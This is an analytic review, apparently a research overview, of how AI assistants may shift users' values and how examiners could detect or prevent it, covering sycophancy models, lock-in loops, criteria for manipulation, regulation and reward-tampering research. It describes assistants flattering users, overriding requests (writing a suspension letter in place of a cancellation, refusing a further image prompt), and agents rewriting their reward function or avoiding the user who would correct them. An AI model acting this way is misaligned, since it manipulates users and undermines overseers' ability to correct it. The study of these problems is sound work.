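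Flattery can keep people using an assistant even when the gap is large. The paper represents this by multiplying the exponent by 1 − s, where s is the assistant's degree of sycophancy. At a gap of 0.5, people would use an honest assistant (s = 0) 29% of the time and a highly sycophantic one (s = 0.8) 78% of the time.

A flaw in this part of the model is that the pull α stays the same no matter how often people use the assistant, so someone who stopped using it would be pulled just as strongly. In the model, flattery therefore affects how much people use the assistant but not what they come to value. If influence depended on use, as it presumably does, a large mismatch would cause an honest assistant to lose its influence on people sooner than a flattering one.

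### Is there a best set of values?

The model's most important assumption is that each environment has an optimal set of values. The model measures success by closeness to E, so holding people back from E is harmful by definition. But societies can change for the worse. When southern states took the vote from Black men, a white southerner who kept believing in equal voting rights would have been "maladapted" in this model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish good drift from bad, and that attachment to older values may sometimes protect people.

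Their proposed remedy, weakening an assistant's pull whenever its user is far from E, has the same problem because somebody has to know what E is. An examiner who knew E would already have the reference values.

The result about checking holds without this assumption. Suppose E is where a person's experience is leading them, for better or worse. Without any pull from the assistant, the person would be 0.04 behind E, and with a pull of 0.4 they are 0.20 behind. The difference of 0.16 is the assistant's influence, and comparing the assistant with its user still does not detect it.

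It is less certain that real assistants pull people back towards their old values. The persuasion experiments moved people towards whatever position the researchers chose, and in PG-Coevolve an AI could pull simulated people towards the values of later centuries. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant. The model also keeps the same people throughout, so younger generations never replace older ones.

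Some assistants act on an outdated picture of their users. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that used earlier conversations as grounds for questioning or changing what someone had asked for. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant wrote a letter of suspension instead of the cancellation it had been told to write, 75% of people sent it, including 11 who said they still intended to cancel. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

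Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people trust an assistant more when it models them more closely. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions remembered earlier sessions or had a profile of the user, and others had neither. People didn't feel closer to the personalised versions or accept more impossible suggestions from them. After the first session, they were less inclined to take the personalised versions' advice. Closeness and willingness to take advice rose over the five days in every group, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, though months of use might give a different result.

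### Hearing one's own opinion back

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model N − 1 people who share one AI. All N agents are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI builds from everyone's opinions. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. This inflates their confidence, and the AI then learns from their overconfident opinions.

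Let *a* be the AI's trust in each person and *b* each person's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1) × a × b > 1

With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the left side is exactly 1. If each of the 100 people holds one unit of confidence, the AI counts a tenth of a unit from each, for a total of ten. Each person then counts a tenth of the AI's ten units and gets one unit back, so old evidence returns at full strength after every round trip, as though it were new.

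With trust of 0.12, it comes back 1.44 times as strong after each round trip and is 38 times as strong after ten. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect. With trust of 0.05, only a quarter of it comes back each time, and the group converges on the truth.

Two things make the theorem less alarming. First, it shows that the group's final belief won't be exactly right, but the error could be small if the early measurements happened to be good. Second, a popular AI won't necessarily cross the threshold, because trust in each person normally falls as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, *a* would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

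The double counting itself is realistic. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models the same piece of evidence eight times, with each repeat labelled as a repeat. After ordinary training on the task, the repeats still shifted the models' confidence by about as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Training the models to ignore repeats cut the shift by about 90%. In everyday conversation, though, nobody labels which opinions an AI got from its users.

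### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. Copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people revised their views after consulting it. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. In the run about the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the average rose from 0.5, near the middle of the scale, to around 0.9.

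The language model's own leanings may have caused that move to the extreme, since it played every part. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents told to argue for a perspective drift towards the underlying model's biases. Double counting doesn't explain the move, because repeatedly averaging people's opinions can bring them together but wouldn't normally shift their average from 0.5 to 0.9. The simulation also gave its people no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

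Preliminary results from an experiment with real participants give some support to the idea that AI speeds up agreement. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), networks that mixed humans and AI appeared to converge faster, and the human-only network ended up the most polarised.

### Signs of convergence in real use

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from ordinary use in WildChat, a record of conversations that about 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, selected the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If the loop exists, variety should fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

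On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after all three updates that could be tested. Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On one alternative measure, the trend turned upwards after the last update, though the change wasn't statistically significant. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to lower variety, but only two of the links were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

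An update changes many things besides how recent the training data are. People may have asked about different subjects because the new version was better at some tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. The measure also tracks topics rather than positions. Two people who disagree completely about abortion are still discussing the same topic, so measured variety could fall even if a population kept all its disagreements.

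Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied the positions people take in their writing in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an AI. Extensive use of the AI was associated with nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have used it more. We also can't tell from the essays what people believed. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made writing more uniform while its core content stayed the same, as summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

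### From beliefs to values

Qiu and colleagues' theorem is about questions with a true answer. A moral realist could apply it directly to values by treating moral intuitions as noisy measurements of moral facts. On other views of morality, a group can't converge on a false value in the theorem's sense, but it could still become overconfident. For example, someone unsure how much farm animals matter might take an AI's agreement as an independent second opinion when the AI's view partly reflects their own.

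People may also give less weight to agreement when the question is about values. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a majority view among several AI agents swayed people fastest and most on informative tasks, but the pattern differed on normative ones.

A model of writing style may suit values better, because it doesn't require a true answer. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, assume that each writer has a preferred style and settles somewhere between that style and the AI's. Suppose values work the same way. One person would prefer to give health a weight of 0.8, another would prefer 0.2, and each settles halfway between their preference and the AI's weight.

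| | First person | Second person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| AI fixed at 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| AI retrained on both people | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Retraining changes where the two people end up but not how far apart they are. Half of their disagreement survives because each person keeps their original preference. If the position each person reached became their new preference, the disagreement would keep halving toward zero. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults mostly fluctuate around settled tendencies gives some reason to expect that people will keep their original preferences, but the data predate chatbots.

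The retrained AI ends up with a weight of 0.5, which is also the two people's average. An examiner who compared the AI with that average would find a perfect match, even though the people now disagree half as much as they did before. Surveying more users wouldn't reveal this change if the AI had influenced them all. Comparing them with people who didn't use the AI might reveal it, but those people's values could also have changed if society's norms had shifted in response to the users.

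## How can a legitimate change of values be told from manipulation?

An examiner needs a rule for which changes in people's values to accept. Updating the reference values whenever people change their minds would sometimes mean accepting changes that an AI manipulated them into, but never updating them would hold people to views they had good reason to give up. A *legitimate change* leaves the later values fit to serve as reference values. *Manipulation* is illegitimate influence, though people disagree about what makes it illegitimate. Most of the criteria that researchers have proposed classify brainwashing correctly but are less reliable for flattery.

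Suppose two people each give loyalty to friends and family a weight of 0.7 and personal independence a weight of 0.3. A year later, both give loyalty 0.4 and independence 0.6. One is a student whose teacher assigned novels and essays on both sides of the question and gave good marks to students who disagreed with the teacher. The other used a chatbot that praised him whenever he put himself first. A rule that uses only the weights before and after could not tell the two cases apart, for the same reason that it could not tell Bob's from Diana's. Yet most people would trust the student's new values more than the chatbot user's.

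### How the change came about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Ammann develops the argument in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. On this account, legitimacy depends on how a change happened, not on whether the new values are good, so judging it doesn't require choosing between the person's earlier and later standards.

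Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and gradually learns to appreciate the music. A woman joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but the man directed the change himself and could have slowed or stopped it at any point. A third person becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps showing them videos about jazz. Ammann finds this case unclear because nobody coerced the person, but they didn't seek the change and the platform had commercial reasons for its choices.

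The flattered user resembles the third person. He could have closed the app at any time, while the student may have had to attend the class. The user therefore had more control than the student if control means only being free to leave, but less if it also requires noticing that a change is under way. Ammann regards the account as provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education, where people often have little choice about who influences them.

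A simpler criterion is that nobody deceived the person. This would rule out a chatbot that invented stories about the user's friends, but not one that flattered the user without saying anything false, by praising some choices and keeping quiet about others. People also disagree about what honesty requires. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from an AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some a willingness to express unpopular views.

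Other definitions focus on whether the influence is hidden. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a definition on which an AI manipulates people if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them, and does so intentionally and covertly. The system acts intentionally if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, even if it doesn't think as humans do. This excludes influence that happens by chance. Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know the specific ways the system is trying to change them.

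But covertness is at best a rough sign of manipulation. People can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it, and flattery can work even though the user reads every compliment. Meanwhile, few students know how much a teacher's enthusiasm or choice of books has affected them. One broad definition of "subliminal" techniques covers any influence whose workings or effects people probably won't notice, which would include a lot of good teaching. Its proponents therefore also ask whether the technique makes people much less able to act on their own values. To answer that, an examiner would already have to know whether the student's own values are the old ones or the new ones. Sharma and colleagues' definition of a distorted value judgment has the same difficulty.

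### Changes that nobody intended

Values can also change in a suspect way without manipulation. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. People with adaptive preferences have stopped wanting something because they can't have it, usually without noticing why. Elster contrasted this with learning and with *character planning*, in which people deliberately try to want what is available to them.

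Elster's account suggests two signs that a preference is adaptive. Adaptive preferences, unlike preferences based on learning, tend to reverse when the missing option returns. Adaptation also usually makes people think worse of what they can't have, whereas character planning makes them think better of what they can. Suppose the flattered user has let his friends down so often that they have stopped calling, and he now says friendship is overrated. If he starts to care about it again as soon as a friend gets in touch, he had probably just adapted to being alone.

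An examiner could look for such reversals, but finding none wouldn't show that a change was legitimate, because the cult member might love jazz for the rest of her life.

Franklin and colleagues cite a related account by the philosopher Ben Colburn, in which covertly produced preferences threaten autonomy because people can't correctly explain why they have them. The student might be able to name the novel that changed her mind. The user could probably give reasons too, but he might have thought of them only after the praise had influenced him.

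### Asking the person

After a year, both the student and the user would probably say they were glad to have changed. The examiner can learn little from the user's approval, because the user judges the year by the weights it left him with. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have similarly argued that when people living with severe deprivation learn to expect little, their satisfaction doesn't show that they have enough.

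The examiner could improve the question by first explaining how the influence worked. The student could learn everything about the teacher's methods and still approve. The user might reconsider if he learned that the chatbot praised him because praise earns high ratings. But if he still approved, the examiner couldn't tell whether he had good reason to or the chatbot had been very effective at influencing him.

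An answer recorded before someone first uses an AI is harder for that AI to corrupt. But both people would probably have said no if the examiner had asked them beforehand whether they wanted to care less about loyalty. Requiring people to approve new values in advance would therefore reject the student's change too, along with most changes that surprise the people who go through them.

It works better to ask people in advance which methods of changing their values they would accept. The student might agree to let a year of reading and argument change what she cares about, while the user might refuse to let a year of compliments do the same. Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes *preference-change preferences*, and distinguish them from *meta-preferences*, which concern what preferences to have. For example, someone with racist instincts may have a meta-preference to be rid of them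 but still object to using hypnosis to do it.

Of the criteria so far, this one separates the two cases most clearly, and the examiner doesn't have to decide how much loyalty matters. But the answers will depend on the wording, since the user might refuse "flattery" and accept "encouragement". Preferring changes that come from calm reflection isn't neutral either. Franklin and colleagues point out that wanting to be guided by reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. They also think a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

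### How far and how fast

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* includes a limit on how much an AI may change someone, whatever method it uses. It compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over the ways things might turn out, and d is a measure of distance. Δ(t) is therefore how far the AI is expected to have moved the person from where the baseline would have left them. The policy is acceptable only if

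Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

The budget B limits the total influence over the whole period, and δ_max limits the gap at any one time.

In the two cases, suppose an AI tutor taught the student. Let each step be a month, and let d be the difference in the weight on independence. For both people, that weight rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.60. If it would have stayed at 0.30 without the AI, d grows by 0.025 a month, and its total over the 12 months is 0.025 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 1.95. But Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. Suppose a human tutor would have raised the student's weight steadily to 0.55.

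| Case | Baseline | Largest gap | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with chatbot | no chatbot | 0.30 | 1.95 |
| Student with AI tutor | no tutor | 0.30 | 1.95 |
| Student with AI tutor | human tutor | 0.05 | 0.33 |

With B = 1 and δ_max = 0.2, the chatbot fails and the AI tutor passes, but only because the examiner had already accepted the human tutor's influence as legitimate. If the examiner compared the chatbot with a flattering friend, it might pass too.

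The formula has two other weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the whole distance from the baseline. An AI could move someone by 0.2 overnight and pass, while one that moved them by 0.3 over ten years would fail. A true speed limit would cap how much the gap grows at each step. The formula also compares only averages. If an AI was equally likely to raise or lower someone's weight by 0.2, the average wouldn't change, so the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

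Bounded influence is one of five conditions in the paper. The AI tries to maximise its estimate of the person's well-being using only policies that meet these conditions. This table applies the conditions to the student and the user.

| Condition | What it requires | Student | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict among the person's wants, goals, identity and values | may fail if the class sets her against her family | may pass because praise eases his guilt |
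| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences | passes | passes |
| Bounded influence | Limited distance from the baseline | depends on the baseline | depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that affect preferences | passes | fails if the chatbot misled him about his friends |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping the person's options open when it is unclear what they want | passes | fails if he loses his friends |

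The chatbot may do better on inner coherence, because flattery reassures people while good teaching often unsettles them. The last two conditions distinguish the cases most clearly, and both concern what happened to the person's beliefs and options more than what the person now values. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their list is the only correct one. They accept that comparing against no intervention works badly when someone's existing path involves harm such as addiction, and they think systems with more influence should face stricter requirements.

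### The criteria can change too

Any criterion for legitimate change depends on a view about how people ought to influence one another, and an AI could change that view too. After a year of praise, the user might think that a good friend never criticises. He would then approve of both his new values and the way he got them. The examiner could ask whether he came to that opinion about friendship legitimately, but answering would require another criterion, and the AI might have influenced his view of that one too.

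A user's approval of a change in their values is the weakest protection against manipulation, because the change itself can produce that approval. Evidence about how the change happened, such as a transcript, is more robust because it stays the same when the user's values change. But people have to interpret the transcript, and their judgment may also have been influenced by years of talking to the same AI.

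One answer is to judge a change of values by the procedure that produced it. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works. People can accept losing an election if officials counted the votes properly, and they could likewise accept a change of values they dislike if it came about properly. Ammann concedes that this standard would generally forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. It also doesn't end the regress, because somebody has to choose the procedures. Still, people who disagree about loyalty may agree that cults shouldn't drug their members.

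Another approach is to accept a change as legitimate only if it meets several criteria. If each of three criteria wrongly accepted 20% of manipulated changes, and their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.8% (0.2³). But an AI that changed the user's idea of friendship could corrupt his approval of both the outcome and the method. If all three criteria failed in the same cases, the figure would stay at 20%. The criteria therefore need different sources of evidence, such as transcripts, answers from before the person used the AI, and comparisons with people who didn't use it. Requiring all the criteria to be met also rejects more legitimate changes. If each criterion wrongly rejected 10% of them, again independently, the three together would reject about 27%.

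A third option is to write the standards down before anyone uses the AI, so that it can't influence them, but then the drafters' mistakes stay in force. In the 1830s several Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writing, and standards written there then might have classed an argument against slavery as corruption. A slow amendment procedure would help, because it would give an AI less chance to rewrite the standards quickly but still let a population change them if its values had shifted over decades.

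### Standards now in use

AI developers and lawmakers have had to write rules without settling these questions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the 2024 draft included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which, taken literally, would also stop a model from teaching well. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* instead asked models to help people make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda.

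The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five central values, one of which is human agency. OpenAI explains this as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In guidance on reflection quoted by Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), OpenAI criticises both models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

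The teacher does well by this standard and the flattering chatbot does badly. The rule also prevents a model from justifying manipulation on the grounds that the person would approve after ideal reflection. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

The Spec's "red lines" haven't changed, according to Mowshowitz. In an earlier version reposted on CSDN, OpenAI said it would not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That wording covers a propagandist more clearly than a chatbot that learned to flatter from its users' ratings. The Spec's defaults on agency come closer to covering the chatbot, but OpenAI said in 2025 that users and developers could override most of the Spec's guidelines, so someone who had come to enjoy flattery might ask for more. OpenAI says its current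 models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people through evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Anthropic also wants people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. It worries that, because Claude talks to so many people, pushing its views could affect society far more than one person pushing the same views.

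As a practical test, the constitution says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. A teacher could tell the class why each book was on the reading list, whereas a chatbot that praised people to win their approval would have more reason to conceal what it was doing. But the test depends on the AI's discomfort, and an AI with bad values might feel none.

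Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. To prove a violation, a regulator would need to show what people would have decided without the technique, a baseline much like the one in Kanwal and Tran's formula.

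Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman criticised the European Parliament's 2023 draft for protecting behaviour and overlooking preferences, and the final text still refers to behaviour. An AI could distort someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to prove. For example, the flattered user's values shifted a little each month, and perhaps no single conversation caused a harmful decision.

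One proposal would ban AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. This would extend the law to gradual changes in preferences. But a good AI tutor also changes preferences on purpose, so a court would still need a criterion for which changes count as distortion.

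## Which kinds of check hold up when values move?

No single check catches every failure. The most informative practical design is to record people's answers before they start using an AI, randomly assign them to use it or go without, and then compare the two groups' later answers.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use an envelope to explain the underlying problem. An AI that must pursue whatever goal was in the envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal. If it must pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it must pursue what the envelope would have contained had the AI never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by it. Similarly, an examiner choosing reference values can use people's past answers, their later answers, or an estimate of what they would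 have answered without the AI.

### Recording answers once

The easiest check compares the AI with a snapshot of people's answers recorded on a known date, ideally before anyone used the system. The AI can't change those answers afterwards. If a new version gets a different score, the AI must be the cause, because the rest of the test is the same. Developers have to keep the questions out of the AI's training data.

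A snapshot of people's values goes out of date, as tests of factual knowledge already have. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in several factual tests had outdated answers by July 2025. Newer models were more likely to lose marks for giving the current answer. Examiners can update a factual test by looking up the new answers, but to update a value test they have to ask people again. By then, those people may have been using the AI for years, which could have influenced their values.

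### Asking people again

Repeated questioning detects an AI that has fallen behind its users' changing values, but not one that has led users to adopt its own values. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the gap between assistant and user stayed constant however far the user was held back.

When people answer the same question more than once, much of the apparent change is noise, which also limits how well any AI can match their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 59% if they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. An examiner who did the same would discard the slight preferences, where a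 small change in values would show up first.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots, where the same person had given identical answers different scores. In 57% of these cases there was nothing to have a stable view about, as with the reply "Hi there!" to "Hello". In another 32%, people could reasonably have applied different standards on different occasions. Only one case (2%) seemed to be a genuine but unstable preference. Most of the inconsistencies on value-laden content involved competing standards, so an examiner should keep the wording and context of each question fixed to avoid mistaking a change of standard for a change of values.

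Even a real change may have nothing to do with the AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that an earlier trial of ChatGPT had no control group, so changes in participants' loneliness and social lives could have reflected trends in the whole population. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) first recorded whether people would choose an AI or a human to discuss personal issues with, then had them talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It reports that AI support shifted preferences even when people hadn't chosen it. Its nine groups differed in what they talked about and whether they typed or spoke, but all nine used ChatGPT, so comparing them can't show how preferences would have changed over a month without it.

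### Requiring agreement across several dates

An examiner could instead require an AI to match people's values at several dates. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with successive waves of opinion surveys and found that they matched the latest wave best. The study assumes this is desirable, but an examiner using several dates would treat a poor match with earlier waves as a possible fault.

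The person whose weights on health and pleasure shift from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6 would choose one unit of health over one of pleasure now but the reverse later, so no single answer from an AI can match both choices. Offered two units of health or one of pleasure, they would choose health both times (1.4 v 0.3 now, 0.8 v 0.6 later). An AI that chooses pleasure here is wrong whichever date the examiner uses.

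Such verdicts are reliable but cover few questions. Like ParetoUD, which requires agreement among all the sets of values a person could come to hold, this check can't settle questions on which people have changed their minds. If one of the dates were 1800, for example, the examiner might have to leave out questions about slavery.

Dropping disputed questions also gives an AI a way to avoid failing. Suppose its answer to a question conflicts with the original survey. If it persuades enough people to change their answers, the two surveys will disagree and the examiner will discard the question. Fixing the list of questions in advance prevents this, because a mismatch with the earlier survey still counts even if the AI's answer matches the later one. But then every AI fails the questions on which people changed their minds for good reasons.

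### Comparing users with non-users

The following numbers are invented. A developer randomly assigns 1,000 people to use an AI for a year and 1,000 to go without it. Each person then answers one question about values, and the AI answers the same question. Its answers match those of 90% of the users and 78% of the non-users. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

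√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

The 12-point gap is therefore about seven standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. Random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start, so the AI almost certainly influenced its users. This conclusion holds only if the AI answered without personal information, because an assistant that knew its users could match them better than it matched strangers without having changed them.

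The gap doesn't show whose values are better, or whether the AI changed its users' values with good arguments or with flattery. Until the examiner knows, 78% is the safer estimate of how well the AI matches human values, because it comes from people the AI didn't directly influence.

Answers recorded before the trial help separate the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. If both groups had matched the AI 76% of the time at the start, the users' rate would have risen by 14 points and the non-users' by 2, so about 2 of the users' 14 points would probably have occurred without the AI. Earlier answers can also reveal influence that doesn't show up in the match rates. If the AI pushed as many people away from its position as towards it, the two groups could have equal match rates, but more users than non-users would have changed their answers.

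A trial must be large to detect a small effect. With match rates near 78%, each group would need nearly 14,000 people for a gap of one point to equal two standard errors. Participants also don't always do as they are told. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If 15% of each group in the invented trial did the opposite of what the researchers asked, the gap would shrink from 12 points to 8.4. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep a comparison group free of AI even for one writing task. Its participants had to work in full-screen mode, and those writing without AI couldn't paste in text, but the researchers still couldn't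 rule out someone using AI on another device.

It also matters whether the comparison group has used the system before. Gauthier and colleagues analysed 4,965 people who spent about seven weeks on their assigned feeds. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

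Comparing only long-term users with people who had just quit would have missed this influence. The study measured political attitudes, not values, and found no significant change in partisanship, but an AI's effects on values could persist in the same way.

More than a billion people now use AI, so people who have never used it are increasingly rare and probably unusual in other ways. They also talk to users, read text that AI helped to write and live under norms that users help to shape. Suppose the non-users in the invented trial would have matched the AI 70% of the time if it didn't exist, but this indirect influence raised that to 78%. The AI's full effect on users would then be 20 points, but the trial would show only 12. Assigning whole towns or schools would reduce this spillover, but the trial would need many of them, and influence that spreads through national media would remain.

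Researchers can withhold AI from people, but doing so is expensive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than thirty assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. At $40 a week, keeping 1,000 people off AI for a year would cost about $2.1 million in payments alone, and anyone who valued AI at more than that rate would probably refuse to take part.

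People also replace AI with something else when they can't use it. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and some participants said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A similar trial of values would therefore compare AI's influence with that of whatever replaced it. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, so even a short break can have effects that outlast it. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure values, but their method could be used to do so.

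An easier option is to give a new version of an AI to randomly chosen users first. This would isolate the new version's influence but miss any influence that the old and new versions share.

### Estimating values without the AI

When everyone has been exposed to an AI, the examiner can only estimate how people's values would have developed without it. Comparing their actual values with that estimate can, in principle, detect influence on a whole society, which using a comparison group can't.

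But the estimate may be badly wrong. If a company had launched a chatbot in 1990, just before American disapproval of same-sex relations began to fall, an examiner who extended the earlier flat trend would have blamed the chatbot for the whole fall. Estimates for one person are no more reliable. Suppose the meal-planning user would have given health a weight of 0.65 without the assistant. If an examiner estimated 0.45, the assistant would wrongly lose marks for choosing health.

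### Removing the AI's reason to change people

People's later approval would be better evidence if the AI had gained nothing by influencing it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method called current-reward-function optimisation. At each step, the AI imagines possible futures, scores all of them with the reward function it has now, and acts on the best plan. If people later update the reward function, it plans again with the new one. An ordinary AI maximises Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force then. The modified AI at time k maximises

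Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

An AI that judges its plans by its current reward function gains nothing by securing an easier one for later. But it might still try to prevent updates so that its future self keeps pursuing its current goal. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the AI plan as if the current function would guide all its future actions, which leaves it no reason to seek or resist updates.

A small grid example illustrates the difference. An AI should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects the mistake. An ordinary AI rewrites the function to reward both and collects everything. An AI that uses the current function but anticipates updates avoids the user. One that uses the current function and ignores future updates neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function.

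The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the AI's actions. A function stored on a computer might meet that condition, but a person's values don't, because they also affect what the person does. A meal planner that scores meals by today's standard of health could still raise its scores by making its user care more about health, since the user would then eat better. Everitt and colleagues leave developing and testing practical algorithms to later work.

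Armstrong and colleagues set a stricter condition. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not change. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is easy and worth 10 points, or a doctor, which is worth 1. Asking reveals a fact if both parents would give the same answer. But if the child knows the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

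Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default course of action and having the AI pursue the goal it would have learned if it had followed that default. The researchers tested this on a small grid, where the default was to ask the mother. The AI lost 0.1 points for each move.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner expects | Ordinary learner gets, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner gets |
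|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor, and the AI knows it | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker and father doctor, and the AI knows it | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

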